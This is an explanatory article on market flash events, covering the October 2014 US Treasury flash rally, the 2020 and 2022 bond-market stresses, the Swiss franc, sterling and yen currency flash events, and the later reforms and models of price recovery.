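On the morning of 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds jumped and fell back within 12 minutes, with no news to explain either move. There was no trading halt, and no trades were cancelled. The U.S. Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), written by staff at five US agencies including the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructs the morning from trading records.

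### Prices, yields and two linked markets

A ten-year Treasury note is US government debt that pays fixed interest and returns its face value after ten years. Its yield is the annual return to someone who buys it now and holds it until it is repaid. Because the payments are fixed, a buyer who pays more earns a lower yield. A note that pays $2 a year and $100 at the end yields 2% at a price of $100, but only about 0.95% at $110. Yields were near 2% that October, so a fall of 16 basis points (0.16 percentage points) in the ten-year yield meant a price rise of roughly 1.4%.

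Traders can buy the notes themselves, in the cash market, or buy futures on them. In the cash market, bank dealers and high-frequency firms trade the newest notes with each other in electronic order books, mainly on the platforms BrokerTec and eSpeed. Pension funds and other investors usually trade with a bank dealer, by telephone or by asking several dealers for a quote. Treasury futures trade on an exchange owned by CME Group, and each ten-year contract covers $100,000 of notes.

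Arbitrage keeps the prices of Treasury notes and futures very close together. When the largest high-frequency firms traded futures in Chicago, the same group of firms often traded the notes about five milliseconds later, barely longer than a signal takes to reach the cash platforms in New Jersey. (The agencies' staffs called these firms principal trading firms because they could not clearly define high-frequency trading.) Until 1992, only dealers approved by the Federal Reserve could use the platforms where dealers trade with each other. High-frequency firms gained access in the mid-2000s, and by 2014 they did more than half of the trading there.

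### Twelve minutes

Investors were already uneasy about European growth and the spread of Ebola. Many had also borrowed to bet that interest rates would rise, and were buying Treasuries to close those bets at a loss. At 8:30 a.m. the government reported that September retail sales, excluding cars, had fallen by 0.2%, when economists had expected a rise of 0.2%. Based on the previous two years, a surprise of that size should have lowered the ten-year yield by about two basis points, but the yield fell by 11 in 25 minutes.

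Over the next hour trading surged while the order books thinned. Then, with no further news, the yield dropped from 2.02% at 9:33:19 to 1.86% at 9:39:39, and was back at 1.99% by 9:44:35. Trading volume during these minutes was six to ten times its usual level, yet between 9:30 and 9:45 the depth in the ten-year note was about a fifth of its average for that time of day.

Over the day, the yield moved within a range of 37 basis points and closed six basis points below its opening level. The range had been wider on only three days since 1998, and each time a major policy announcement had moved the market. The widest range, 55 basis points, came in March 2009, when the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy Treasuries.

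### How dealers and high-frequency firms responded

The table shows who traded the ten-year note and its future, and how much of the trading was self-trading, in which the same firm is both buyer and seller.

| Share of trading | Whole day | Price rising, 9:33 to 9:39 | Price falling, 9:39 to 9:45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency firms, notes | 54.8% | 73.5% | 62.3% |
| Bank dealers, notes | 35.7% | 21.4% | 33.6% |
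| High-frequency firms, futures | 59.4% | 68.4% | 56.6% |
| Bank dealers, futures | 17.6% | 14.1% | 24.5% |
| Self-trading, notes | 4.2% | 14.9% | 1.2% |
| Self-trading, futures | 4.2% | 11.5% | 4.8% |

High-frequency firms and bank dealers both traded larger volumes than usual, but they protected themselves in different ways. High-frequency firms kept their buying and selling prices close together and cut the quantities they offered at those prices. Bank dealers moved their prices further apart, and for short periods while the price was rising they offered few or no notes for sale in the cash order books. High-frequency firms then supplied about 80% of the depth near the best price for the notes, and dealers supplied less than 15%.

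As in the E-mini in 2010, the bid-ask spread gave little warning. In the ten-year future it averaged 1.2 times the minimum price increment that day, compared with about 1.05 on calm days. But a trader buying $100 million of notes, a large but ordinary amount, would have had to accept offers far beyond the best one.

As the price rose, some of the high-frequency firms' programs bought aggressively by accepting sellers' offers, while others sold through standing offers. The purchases and sales roughly cancelled out, so the firms' combined net position hardly changed. When the staffs looked at individual programs, they found that most of the aggressive buying added to positions the programs already held, so it was not market makers hedging by buying back notes they had sold. The programs that sold probably kept the price from skipping levels without any trades.

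Self-trading can happen by accident when one of a firm's trading programs buys what another is selling. Ownership doesn't change, but the trade still adds to the visible volume. Between 9:33 and 9:39, self-trades accounted for close to a fifth of the excess of buyer-initiated over seller-initiated trades in the ten-year note. Other programs could have mistaken these trades for real demand. But self-trading was also common on calm days, and Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues called its contribution unclear in their slides, *Joint Staff Report*.

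### No pause and no cancelled trades

CME had circuit breakers for extremely rapid moves in futures, but the cash platforms had none. Trading continued without interruption in both markets during the 12 minutes, so no safeguard stopped the rise. The platforms and the exchange did not cancel or adjust any of the trades the staffs examined. Someone who bought $100 million of ten-year notes at the top and sold them five minutes later lost more than $1 million.

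Stop orders, which had caused the last plunge of the E-mini in 2010, were also nearly absent. The cash platforms did not accept them, and the rise triggered only a few in futures. Those few traded very close to their trigger prices, so there was no chain reaction for a safeguard like CME's stop logic to interrupt.

A price can therefore return to its earlier level without a trading halt. This doesn't show that the 2010 pause was useless, because the E-mini's order book had almost emptied by the time trading paused, whereas in the 2014 Treasury market someone was always willing to trade near the last price.

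### What turned the price

The U.S. Treasury and the other agencies found no single cause for the rise or the reversal. They looked for one very large order and did not find one. Two large futures purchases near the start, of 3,000 contracts at 9:33:45 and 2,100 at 9:34:07, reduced the depth of the order book, but orders of that size were common and usually moved prices little. At about 9:34 a few firms cancelled so many orders far from the market price that the exchange's computer slowed down. Some trading programs change their behaviour when they detect such delays, but the agencies could not tell whether that mattered.

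The only specific clue about the reversal is that at about 9:39 several large sell orders, mostly in the 30-year future, became visible to traders as the price rose, and the price turned at the same moment. CME showed traders only the ten best price levels on each side of the futures book, and between half and nine-tenths of all waiting orders lay beyond those levels. A large sell order 15 levels above the market, for example, would be hidden from other traders until the price had risen five levels, when it would appear on every screen at once.

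Most of those offers never traded, because the price did not reach them. If they turned the market, it was because they were visible. Programs that respond to the balance of visible orders could have stopped buying because there were far more sell orders than buy orders. The staffs claimed only that the offers and the reversal coincided. Deep offers in the E-mini's book had a tiny average effect, which is a reason to doubt that these offers turned the market, though that average came mostly from calmer days.

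The staffs were more confident in ruling out a big investor who had to keep buying whatever the price. Asset managers had bought futures heavily after the retail sales figures, which helps explain the morning's fall in yields. But between 9:33 and 9:45, no group in the cash market changed its net position much, and the changes in futures were modest. Hedge funds sold futures as prices rose and unwound those sales to varying degrees as prices fell.

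The agencies' main data left out trading between dealers and their customers, which the New York Fed's *October 15 Dealer to Customer Analysis* later covered. It found no unusual volume during the 12 minutes, and dealers' quotes to customers mostly stayed tight, widening only temporarily. The spike seems to have happened largely among professional traders, with most investors neither causing it nor rushing to trade on it.

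### Did the trouble start with the notes?

Sixteen months later, JPMorgan analysts led by Joshua Younger proposed that the cash market for Treasury notes had broken down first and that futures were catching up, according to ThinkAdvisor's *JPMorgan has new theory about what really caused the flash rally*. The common view was that the futures market had stopped working properly and the problem had spread to the notes.

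His team's main evidence was the order of events. Trading in the ten-year note surged shortly before the yield plunged, while trading in the ten-year future peaked after the yield had reached its low. Futures were also cheaper to trade that day, and their depth was more evenly spread across price levels. The team saw a similar pattern on 11 February 2016, when the ten-year yield fell to about 1.53% and rebounded within roughly an hour.

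The absence of dealers' offers in the cash order books fits this account. But the timing of peak volume is weak evidence of where a disturbance began, since a market can be busiest while reacting to another. Depth had shrunk in both markets before 9:33, and the offers that appeared at the reversal were in futures. JPMorgan, itself a major Treasury dealer, linked the cash market's weakness to regulations that made it more expensive for banks to hold bonds. That may explain the long-term trend but not why the yield plunged at 9:33.

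Share trading is another possible cause, because the US stock market had opened at 9:30. Levine, Hale and Floridi argue in *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* that tiny flash crashes in individual shares during the next three minutes contributed. The joint staffs had found no clear link with the opening, and little sign of extra trading between Treasuries and the E-mini. Shares may still have had an indirect influence, but a coincidence in timing on one morning is weak evidence for it.

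### March 2020: sellers who needed cash

Treasury prices fell for more than a week in March 2020, and private buyers did not reverse the fall. The pandemic had at first driven investors into Treasuries for safety, lowering the ten-year yield to about 0.54% on 9 March. Then many investors needed cash and sold whatever they could sell most easily. By 18 March the yield had risen to about 1.18%, even though share prices were collapsing fast enough to trigger the market-wide circuit breakers. A collapse in share prices would normally send investors into government bonds.

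Foreign investors alone sold about $300 billion of Treasury notes and bonds that month. Mutual funds sold Treasuries to cover customer withdrawals. Some hedge funds had bought notes with borrowed money and sold futures against them to profit from a small price difference. As markets became more volatile, these funds had to put up more collateral, and many sold their notes to exit the trade. Bank dealers bought until they had little room for more.

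On 12 March 2020 the Federal Reserve offered $1.5 trillion in short-term loans against securities such as Treasuries. Dealers took little of it. The loans helped dealers pay for the Treasuries they held, but these stayed on their books and limited how much more they could buy. The Federal Reserve then began buying Treasuries itself. It announced at least $500 billion of purchases on 15 March, was soon buying as much as $75 billion a day, and removed the overall limit on 23 March. Its Treasury holdings grew from about $2.5 trillion on 11 March to about $3.6 trillion on 8 April.

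### September 2022: pension funds and British gilts

On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and the yield on its 30-year bonds, called gilts, rose from under 4% to about 5% within days. A rise in yield from 4% to 5% cuts the price of a 30-year gilt that pays 4% a year from £100 to about £85.

Many pension schemes had put money into funds that borrowed to buy gilts, a strategy called liability-driven investment. Suppose such a fund has £100 million of its own capital and £200 million of loans, so it holds £300 million of gilts, three times its capital. If gilts fall 15%, its holdings are worth £255 million and its capital is down to £55 million. To get back to three times its capital, it must cut its holdings to £165 million by selling £90 million of gilts into a falling market. Those sales lower the price further, which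 forces other funds to sell as well.

The funds could avoid selling if the pension schemes sent them more capital, but many schemes needed days or weeks to do that. Potential buyers could see that more forced sales were coming and had good reason to wait. Bank of England staff later attributed at least half of the fall in gilt prices to the funds' forced selling.

On 28 September 2022 the Bank of England said it would buy long-dated gilts for 13 trading days, at up to £5 billion a day. The 30-year yield dropped by about a percentage point that day. The Bank could have bought £65 billion under the original terms but bought £19.3 billion. The fixed end date gave the funds time to raise capital, and the Bank had sold all the gilts by January 2023.

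Both episodes lasted for days and began with real news, so neither was a flash event. A pause of a few minutes would have helped little, because the sellers would still have needed cash when trading resumed. The traders behind the October 2014 spike, by contrast, could simply stop buying.

### Trade reporting and price limits since 2014

In December 2014, CME introduced new price limits for some interest-rate futures and options to deter sharp moves caused by thin order books. The IMF working paper *Fragilities in the U.S. Treasury Market* (2015) recommended better safeguards, along with incentives for firms to keep supplying liquidity.

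The agencies needed special access to trading records to investigate the spike. Since 10 July 2017, brokers that belong to FINRA have had to report their Treasury trades to it (*From the Vault*, New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, 2019). Since March 2024, FINRA has also published individual trades in the newest notes and bonds at the end of each day. These records make it easier to investigate an event afterwards, but they are published too late to help a trader decide whether a sudden price is real.

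The joint staffs had suggested studying whether firms that use automated trading in Treasuries should have to register. In February 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that would have required many of them to register as dealers, but a federal court in Texas struck down the rule that November.

### Central clearing and its deadlines

Under the largest reform, more Treasury trades go through a clearing house after they are agreed. The clearing house takes on the risk that either side fails to pay, and it nets its members' trades. If a dealer buys $100 million of a note from one firm and sells $100 million of it to another, the two trades cancel out, and the dealer has no notes to receive or deliver.

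High-frequency firms mostly stayed outside the Treasury clearing house, and by 2015 non-members traded more than members on the dealers' platforms. The platform operator is the counterparty to both sides of each trade. If only one side belonged to the clearing house, only that half of the transaction went through it, and the clearing house could not see the risk in the other half, as the National Law Review's *To IDB or to ECN* explains.

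In December 2023 the SEC adopted rules that will close this gap. Clearing house members will have to clear Treasury purchases and sales that they make as the operator of such a platform, or with a registered broker or government securities dealer. They must also clear most repos, which are short-term loans secured by Treasuries. Trades with central banks and private individuals are exempt.

The SEC originally planned to apply the rules to purchases and sales from the end of 2025 and to repos from mid-2026. In February 2025, after several trade associations asked for more time, it postponed both dates by a year (Barbuscia and Gillison, 2025). The deadlines are now 31 December 2026 for purchases and sales and 30 June 2027 for repos (SEC, *Treasury Clearing Implementation*). Mark Uyeda, the commissioner in charge of the change, said in September 2026 that the SEC did not currently intend to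 extend them again (Mondaq, *The Desk*). In October 2026, the SEC exempted some repos with foreign firms and between affiliated companies (SEC, 2026).

Clearing would not have prevented the 2014 spike, since it does not add buyers or sellers to an order book. It makes it less likely that a firm's failure after a sudden price move will cause its trading partners to fail too. It might also have helped in March 2020, when dealers ran out of capacity to take on more trades. Michael Fleming and Frank Keane of the New York Fed estimated in 2021 that clearing all dealers' trades would have cut what they had to pay and deliver each day by about 70% at the height of that month's trading.

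In a related change, the SEC approved rules on 27 November 2026 that let CME's two clearing houses set collateral jointly for both sides of a trade in notes and futures, such as the hedge funds', according to Trading Center's *CME, via libera SEC al cross-margining sui Treasury* (2026). CME planned to start on 7 December. A firm whose notes and futures largely offset each other will need less collateral, which should reduce forced sales when both prices move together. But the clearing houses can still demand more collateral. And in March 2020 the hedge funds got into trouble because the prices of notes and futures stopped moving together.

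## Currency flash events of 2015, 2016 and 2019

No exchange or regulator can stop all trading in a currency. The major currencies trade around the clock during the working week, mostly under private agreements between banks, trading firms and their customers. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), an inquiry by a group of central banks, there were 60 or 70 electronic platforms at the time. No rule required platforms for spot trading, the near-immediate exchange of one currency for another, to have trading halts. The two main spot platforms, EBS and Thomson Reuters Matching, had no circuit breakers, although CME, where the main currency futures trade, did. Market makers had no formal duty to quote prices, so each firm decided for itself when to stop.

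Many firms also show the same order on several platforms. If a firm enters an order to buy £5 million on each of four platforms, traders see £20 million of demand. Once one order is filled, the firm cancels the other three, and £15 million of visible depth disappears without a trade.

### Swiss franc, 15 January 2015

From September 2011 the Swiss National Bank kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs by promising to buy unlimited amounts of foreign currency. In December 2014 its chairman, Thomas Jordan, repeated the promise. But the euro kept weakening, and the bank would have had to buy ever larger amounts, according to its *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate* (2015). At 9:30 a.m. London time on 15 January 2015, the bank ended the minimum rate without warning.

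*Judgment Day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that buy orders for more than €450 million, presumably the central bank's, disappeared from EBS 15 seconds before the announcement. The price hardly moved until 44 seconds after it, which suggests that few traders expected the news. The euro then fell below the floor, and for a few seconds at a time nobody on EBS was bidding for euros.

Cielinska, Joseph and colleagues (2017) describe in *Gauging market dynamics using trade repository data* how the euro fell to its low of 0.85 francs at 9:49. The franc had risen 41% from 1.20 per euro (1.20/0.85 ≈ 1.41). By about 10:10 the euro was back at 1.05 francs, where it stayed for most of the day, and the franc closed 14% higher.

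Real news drove this move, so a full return to 1.20 was never likely. The fall from 1.20 to about 1.05 lasted, and only the further fall to 0.85 was an overshoot, which the market reversed in about 20 minutes.

A shortage of willing sellers of francs probably caused the overshoot. Cielinska and colleagues found that the big dealer banks traded little with customers in currency forwards (agreements to exchange currencies at a later date) for the first 15 minutes. They then gradually traded more, mostly buying francs, even though the franc soon began to fall back and the banks risked a loss.

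On EBS, which records whether each order comes from a keyboard or a computer interface, people did more than programs to supply the missing orders. In the first 23 minutes, people supplied the waiting order in 51% of trading volume and traded against one in only 21%. Banks' programs, used mostly to carry out customers' orders or hedge, accounted for over 79% of the franc's rise.

Some of that hedging came from dealers who had sold Swiss companies and others options that protected against a stronger franc. As the franc rose, these dealers had to trade more to keep their own risk steady. Breedon and colleagues estimate that the ten largest dealers might have needed to trade about €4.5 billion to stay hedged for every 1% move in the euro against the franc.

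Shortly after 9:53, bids for about €4 billion appeared on EBS. The data are anonymous, but the size of the bids suggests that the central bank had returned. It kept changing their price, so few traded, but everyone could see them. The journal version of *Judgment day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the central bank helped more by signalling than by trading. The Bank for International Settlements also credits the central bank with giving others the confidence to return. But the euro had begun to recover at 9:49, about four minutes before these bids appeared, so they could have supported the recovery but not started it.

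CME suspended trading in franc futures, which left EBS as the main source of prices. Even there, five trades of €1 million each went through at 0.0015 francs per euro, so each brought in 1,500 francs instead of roughly a million. EBS confirmed that the traders had made errors, and the two sides settled the matter outside the platform.

### Brokers and their customers' debts

The franc's rise ruined some brokers because their customers had borrowed heavily to trade. Suppose a customer deposits 2,400 francs and buys €100,000 at 1.20 francs per euro, a position worth 120,000 francs. A stop order at 1.19 should limit the loss to 1,000 francs, but if the first available buyer pays only 1.00, the customer loses 20,000 francs and owes the broker 17,600. The broker has usually made a matching trade with a bank, and must pay the bank whether or not the customer pays.

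The customer would still have owed most of this debt without the overshoot. If the customer had sold at 1.05, the loss would have been 15,000 francs and the debt 12,600. A trading halt might have let the customer sell at that price, but it could not have restored the floor.

Customers of FXCM, a large US broker, ended up owing it $225 million, and it needed a $300 million emergency loan from the investment company Leucadia (CNNMoney, 2015). The two-year loan had an initial interest rate of 10% and gave Leucadia a share of the proceeds if FXCM was sold, according to a company statement carried by Mondo Visione. FXCM dealt with customers' debts case by case and reportedly wrote some off (Finance Magnates, *FXCM Inc Unveils Revised Terms of Leucadia Agreement, Client Funds Down 25%*). *FXCM with $192.7m Debt, No Guarantee of Deal Restructuring with Leucadia* (Finberg, 2016) reports that FXCM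 still owed Leucadia $192.7 million at the end of 2015, even though it had been selling parts of its business to repay the loan.

Alpari (UK), a London broker, failed. Most of its clients had lost more than they had in their accounts, according to its statement in Mondo Visione's *Alpari* (2015). It announced its insolvency on 16 January, then withdrew the announcement and looked for a buyer, but found none (Bloomberg's *Alpari’s Hobbled U.K. Unit Unable to Find Buyer After Franc Rout*). On 19 January it entered a British insolvency procedure for investment firms. Britain's compensation scheme later paid $48.3 million to 10,444 of its clients, FinanceFeeds reports. The losses also passed to other firms, as Alpari owed $11.4 million to Citi and FXCM (Golovtchenko, 2015, *Alpari UK Owes Citi & FXCM $11.4 Mln as Majority Client Funds*). But Alpari was already weak before the franc moved, having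 lost $9.7 million in 2013.

The trade publication Finance Magnates reported that some brokers complained that banks had filled their orders far below the prices on EBS. Alpari's clients learned that account statements issued after the announcement might be inaccurate, which the publication took as a sign that their trades might be repriced. The currency market had no central exchange, so nobody had the authority to set a single threshold for cancelling trades, as the US stock exchanges had done in 2010.

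### Sterling, 7 October 2016

Sterling fell almost 9% against the dollar in under 40 seconds, just after midnight in London. The table combines spot prices on Thomson Reuters Matching with events in sterling futures at CME.

| London time | Spot price of £1 | Sterling futures |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | $1.2600 | trading normally |
| 00:07:11 | $1.2494 | trading normally |
| 00:07:15 | $1.24 | ten-second pause begins |
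| 00:07:29 | below $1.24 and falling | hit the day's lower limit, $1.2217 |
| 00:07:34 | $1.20 | cannot trade below the limit |
| 00:07:41 | $1.1491, the low | cannot trade below the limit |
| 00:08 to 00:09 | $1.20 to $1.22 | cannot trade below the limit |
| 00:09:29 | volatile | two-minute halt begins |
| 00:11:29 | volatile | reopen with a lower limit |
| 00:11:57 | volatile | second ten-second pause begins |
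| about 00:20 | about 2.2% below the starting price | about 2.2% below the starting price |

Trading was orderly for the first eight seconds, until about 00:07:14. Traders sold heavily, but the gap between buying and selling prices barely changed. By 00:07:34 the selling had used up the waiting bids on several platforms. Bids soon returned, but for several minutes people could trade only in small amounts and at poor prices.

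The Bank for International Settlements could not identify what set off the selling. It found little or no hard evidence of a typing error or a deliberate attempt to push the price down, but could not rule either out. Early commentary blamed a *Financial Times* article about the French president's demand for tough Brexit negotiations, but the article appeared at 00:07:13, ten seconds after the steep fall had begun, and repeated remarks that other news sites had already carried.

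The timing made the market more fragile. London and New York were closed for the night, and several Asian countries, including China, had a public holiday. Some banks also had staff on duty who were less experienced in sterling and had lower risk limits. Bank of England staff used data from the preceding days to estimate how much the gap between buying and selling prices widens with volatility. When the price range within a minute grew by 10 pips (a pip is a hundredth of a cent here), the gap grew by 0.3 pips during the day and 2.0 pips at night. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that the same selling would have done less damage at midday.

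As in the franc event, options hedging probably added to sterling's fall. Records from 12 banks suggest that hedging and customers' orders, including stop orders, could have required up to £3.5 billion of sterling sales between the highest and lowest prices. Just over £2 billion changed hands on Reuters and CME in the ten minutes around the fall. Some of the hedging probably did not take place. The potential selling levelled off near sterling's lowest prices, so the market may have steadied partly because hedgers had little left to sell.

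### How a pause in futures can empty other venues

CME's 2010 pause in the E-mini stopped nearly all trading in S&P 500 futures, but its 2016 pause in sterling futures stopped only a small part of sterling trading, because CME normally handled about 5 to 10% of it. However, some market makers' programs on other platforms relied on CME for both prices and hedging.

Suppose such a program is offering to buy £1 million at $1.2399 on a spot platform. While futures trade at about $1.24, the program can check its price against them and, if its bid is filled, sell futures to cover the risk. Then CME pauses futures trading, and the last futures price stays at $1.24 while spot sterling falls to $1.23. The program cannot determine whether spot is too low or the futures price is out of date. It also has nowhere to sell futures, so it would have to keep any sterling it bought. The program therefore lowers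 or cancels its bid.

Other programs base their prices partly on competitors' quotes, so when bids become fewer and lower, these programs quote more cautiously too. The next sale of £1 million has to go further down the order book, and the larger price change may exceed the limits in more programs, which then stop. People who know that sterling is cheap may still need minutes to restart their programs, even though the original pause lasted only ten seconds.

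On 7 October 2016, nearly five minutes passed between the start of the first pause in sterling futures and the end of the second. The futures traded free of a halt or the price floor for only about 32 seconds of that time. When spot sterling was at $1.15, the futures could not trade below $1.2217, so their price did not reflect the spot market. The problem resembles that of the New York Stock Exchange's slow mode in 2010, when orders bypassed the slowed exchange and went to less liquid venues.

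The evidence that the pause made the fall worse is only circumstantial. The gap between buying and selling prices widened at about the moment the pause began, but sterling had just dropped by more than 1% in a few seconds, which was reason enough for market makers to withdraw. The Bank for International Settlements could not separate the two effects and concluded that the halts may have added to the disorder. The halts are very unlikely to have caused the rebound, because spot sterling hit bottom and regained nearly half its loss within about 20 seconds, while the futures were stuck at their limit.

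Firms that withdrew stayed out for two to 30 minutes, and many needed a person to approve the restart. Many said they were content to have missed the chance to buy sterling at the low. The inquiry recommended that firms prepare their programs for the loss of data from public venues.

### Disputed lows and small losses

No large institution whose failure would threaten the financial system had a material loss from the fall in sterling. Several firms said they had adjusted their risk limits and programs after the franc's rise. Losses fell on those who sold near the bottom, probably including customers with stop orders and customers whose brokers closed their positions automatically. Some retail platforms later required larger deposits for trading sterling.

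Some firms agreed with their trading partners to cancel trades or change their prices. They had no standard way to do this, or to decide what the lowest price had been. The lowest price mattered for barrier options, contracts that begin or end if the currency reaches a set price. An option set to end at $1.15 would have ended if its contract relied on the Reuters low of $1.1491, but stayed in force if it relied on a platform where the low was $1.16. Firms did not feel able to agree on a single low because they feared breaking competition or conduct rules.

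### Yen, 3 January 2019

At 9:36 a.m. in Sydney on 3 January 2019, the yen rose 3% against the US dollar in about 30 seconds. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Recent Japanese Yen Flash Event* (2019) reports that few people were trading. New York had closed, Japan had a public holiday, and many traders elsewhere were still on their New Year break. The yen had risen modestly earlier in response to Apple's cut to its revenue forecast, but no important news came out when it jumped.

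The gap between buying and selling prices for the dollar widened from about 0.02 yen to between one and three yen. The cost of buying $1 million and immediately selling it rose from about ¥20,000 to at least ¥1 million.

Japanese retail investors probably added to the yen's rise. Many had borrowed yen to hold currencies with higher interest rates, such as the Australian dollar, a strategy known as the carry trade. If an investor deposits ¥50,000 to hold ¥1 million of Australian dollars, and the broker closes the position once half the deposit is lost, a 2.5% fall in the Australian dollar against the yen is enough to close it. The broker's program then sells Australian dollars and buys yen, which pushes the yen higher and may close the next investor's position. The automatic sale of a borrower's position when the collateral runs short is called forced liquidation. It later drove much larger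 falls in crypto-assets.

The Reserve Bank of Australia infers this from investors' positions before the event and does not have a record of the forced sales. The order of events is consistent with this inference. The Australian dollar began to fall about 30 seconds after the yen jumped, and within two minutes it had lost 3% against the US dollar and about 7% against the yen. It briefly reached a ten-year low of 67.15 US cents.

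A pause at a broker can make forced liquidation worse. On 17 March 2011, the week after Japan's earthquake, the yen rose by about 4% in 25 minutes while retail brokers' systems were down for their daily break. Customers could not add to their deposits or close positions themselves, so they could not prevent the automatic orders that liquidated their positions.

In 2019 both currencies reversed about half of their moves against the US dollar within a few minutes, and more over the next hour. Traders attributed the Australian dollar's turn to banks and institutional investors who bought at the low. Once the price steadied, market makers' programs may have switched back on, which would explain why the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed so quickly. Data on currency trading were too scattered for the central bank to confirm this.

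### The three events compared

| | Franc, 2015 | Sterling, 2016 | Yen, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | central bank dropped its floor | heavy selling, cause unknown | no news at the time; probably forced liquidation in a thin market |
| Largest move | up 41% against the euro in 19 minutes | down almost 9% against the dollar in 38 seconds | up 3% against the dollar in about 30 seconds |
| Share reversed | about 60% in the next 20 minutes | about 75% within 13 minutes of the low | about half within a few minutes, then more |
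| Who bore the losses | customers who had borrowed, brokers and brokers' creditors | sellers near the low, probably including customers with stop orders | probably Japanese retail investors |

The share of a move that reverses is a poor guide to the damage. The franc reversed a larger share of its move in 20 minutes than the yen did in its first few minutes, yet only the franc's rise is known to have caused a broker to fail. The lasting part of the franc's rise was far larger than the yen's entire move. Someone who held euros all day without borrowing still lost about an eighth of their value in francs.

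Two other currency events from those years reversed at different speeds. On 24 August 2015, as US shares swung at the open, the New Zealand dollar fell by about 10% against the yen in two minutes and recovered fully within 35 minutes. On 10 January 2016, early in the Asian day, the South African rand fell by about 8% against the US dollar in ten minutes and took up to four hours to regain three-quarters of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements found no clear cause for either recovery.

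## Why prices came back within minutes

Part of any sudden fall in price is a discount that buyers demand for taking on risk. The discount shrinks when more buyers share the risk, so a price can rise again without any news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Merton Miller modelled this idea in 1988, and later researchers used it to interpret the Flash Crash. Those researchers agreed far less about what brought the buyers back. Early accounts stressed the five-second pause and the behaviour of high-frequency traders, while later ones gave more weight to limits on what trading firms can hold and to broken links between markets.

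### The discount a seller must accept

In Grossman and Miller's model, an investor wants to sell now, and a buyer for the same quantity will arrive later. Market makers can hold the shares in between, but the price may move against them while they wait. They therefore buy only below the price at which they expect to sell. The size of the discount is

discount = (imbalance × risk × risk aversion) ÷ (1 + M)

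The imbalance is the quantity on sale without a matching buyer. Risk is the variance of the price over the waiting period, and risk aversion is how much compensation traders want for bearing that risk. M is the number of market makers.

The formula follows from the quantity each trader will hold, which equals the discount divided by the product of risk and risk aversion. The seller behaves in the same way and keeps some of the shares rather than accept a still lower price. Together, the seller and the M market makers must hold the whole imbalance, so it equals 1 + M such holdings.

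Suppose the imbalance is 10,000 shares and each trader wants one cent of discount for every 100 shares held.

| Market makers | Traders sharing the risk | Shares each holds | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 cents |
| 4 | 5 | 2,000 | 20 cents |
| 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 50 cents |

When the number of market makers falls from nine to one, the discount grows fivefold, from 10 cents to 50 cents. If the other eight return, the price rises by 40 cents, even though nobody has learned anything new about the company.

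Higher volatility increases the discount even if every market maker stays. In the formula, the discount is proportional to the variance, which is the square of volatility, so the 61% rise in volatility by the middle of 6 May 2010 would multiply the discount by about 2.6 (1.61²). The discount shrinks again as prices steady.

Being present in a market all day also costs money, so firms don't keep enough capital ready for a sale that comes once in several years. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang in which this cost is enough to make crashes possible without bad news.

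The formula doesn't show how long a recovery takes, or whether it comes from a smaller imbalance or from more market makers. Finding that out requires records of who traded.

### Who bought in the recovery

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every regular E-mini trade during market hours from 3 to 6 May 2010, including the account on each side. The E-mini had no official market makers, so they sorted the accounts by trading pattern. The table shows the groups in their December 2010 draft.

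| Group | Accounts | Trading pattern |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | Very many trades, small holdings |
| Market makers | 179 | Small holdings, far fewer trades |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | Net purchases on 6 May of at least 15% of their trading |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | Net sales on 6 May of at least 15% of their trading |
| Small traders | 6,880 | Fewer than ten contracts |
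| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | Everyone else, probably including arbitrageurs |

Accounts were classified as high-frequency traders or market makers based on their trading in the three days before the crash, so that their behaviour during the crash could not affect their labels.

In the 13 minutes of the fall, fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. In the 23 minutes of the recovery, sellers sold and buyers bought more than 110,000 each, net. The imbalance closed because net selling slowed from roughly 6,200 contracts a minute to 4,800, while net buying rose from roughly 3,800 to 4,800.

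Opportunistic traders took most of the excess during the fall. They could hold more than the fast firms, perhaps because they were selling shares at the same time as a hedge. (The draft also says that opportunistic traders added about 70,000 contracts over the fall and recovery, many of them in the rebound. This is hard to square with fundamental buying and selling that roughly matched by then.)

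Fundamental buyers were also more eager than usual to trade immediately. On 6 May, 63% of their orders were priced to trade at once against offers already in the book, up from 46% on the three previous days. For fundamental sellers, the share fell from 47% to 40%. Orders that trade at once push the price, so this helps explain how the E-mini could rise while Waddell & Reed's program was still selling. However, the percentages cover the whole day, not just the recovery.

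These figures are the best evidence that slow buyers bought because they saw a bargain, but the label "fundamental buyer" doesn't show why an account bought. It depends only on what the account had bought by the end of the day. A speculator who had bet on falling prices earlier that week and bought contracts on 6 May to take the profit would get the same label as a pension fund that thought shares were cheap.

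The draft suggests that some investors were slow to buy at the low prices because they could not tell a temporary shortage of buyers from real bad news. Others may already have bought all they could as prices fell earlier in the day, or may have been unable to hedge because other markets were just as disorderly. The researchers could not test these ideas because they did not have data from every venue.

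Market makers don't seem to have led the rebound in futures, since about half of them closed their positions and left the market after the pause. Judging by these groups, the E-mini recovered mainly because the imbalance in the formula shrank, not because M grew.

### How the view of fast traders changed

The 2010 draft concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse by reselling contracts in competition with the original sellers. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the market's volume, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200 contracts. The draft called this the "hot potato" effect.

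The version published in 2017 was more cautious. Its title no longer mentioned the "impact" of high-frequency trading, and its authors said that their comparison of holdings and prices could not establish causes. They found that high-frequency traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell, and that, unlike the market makers, they did not change their pattern significantly while the E-mini was collapsing.

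On the three calmer days, high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of the buying that took contracts from waiting offers, but 58% of it just before the best offer moved up. This looks more like a race to take offers before slower firms update them than like traditional market making. The authors wrote in a summary for the LSE Business Review that high-frequency traders are not simply electronic versions of traditional market makers.

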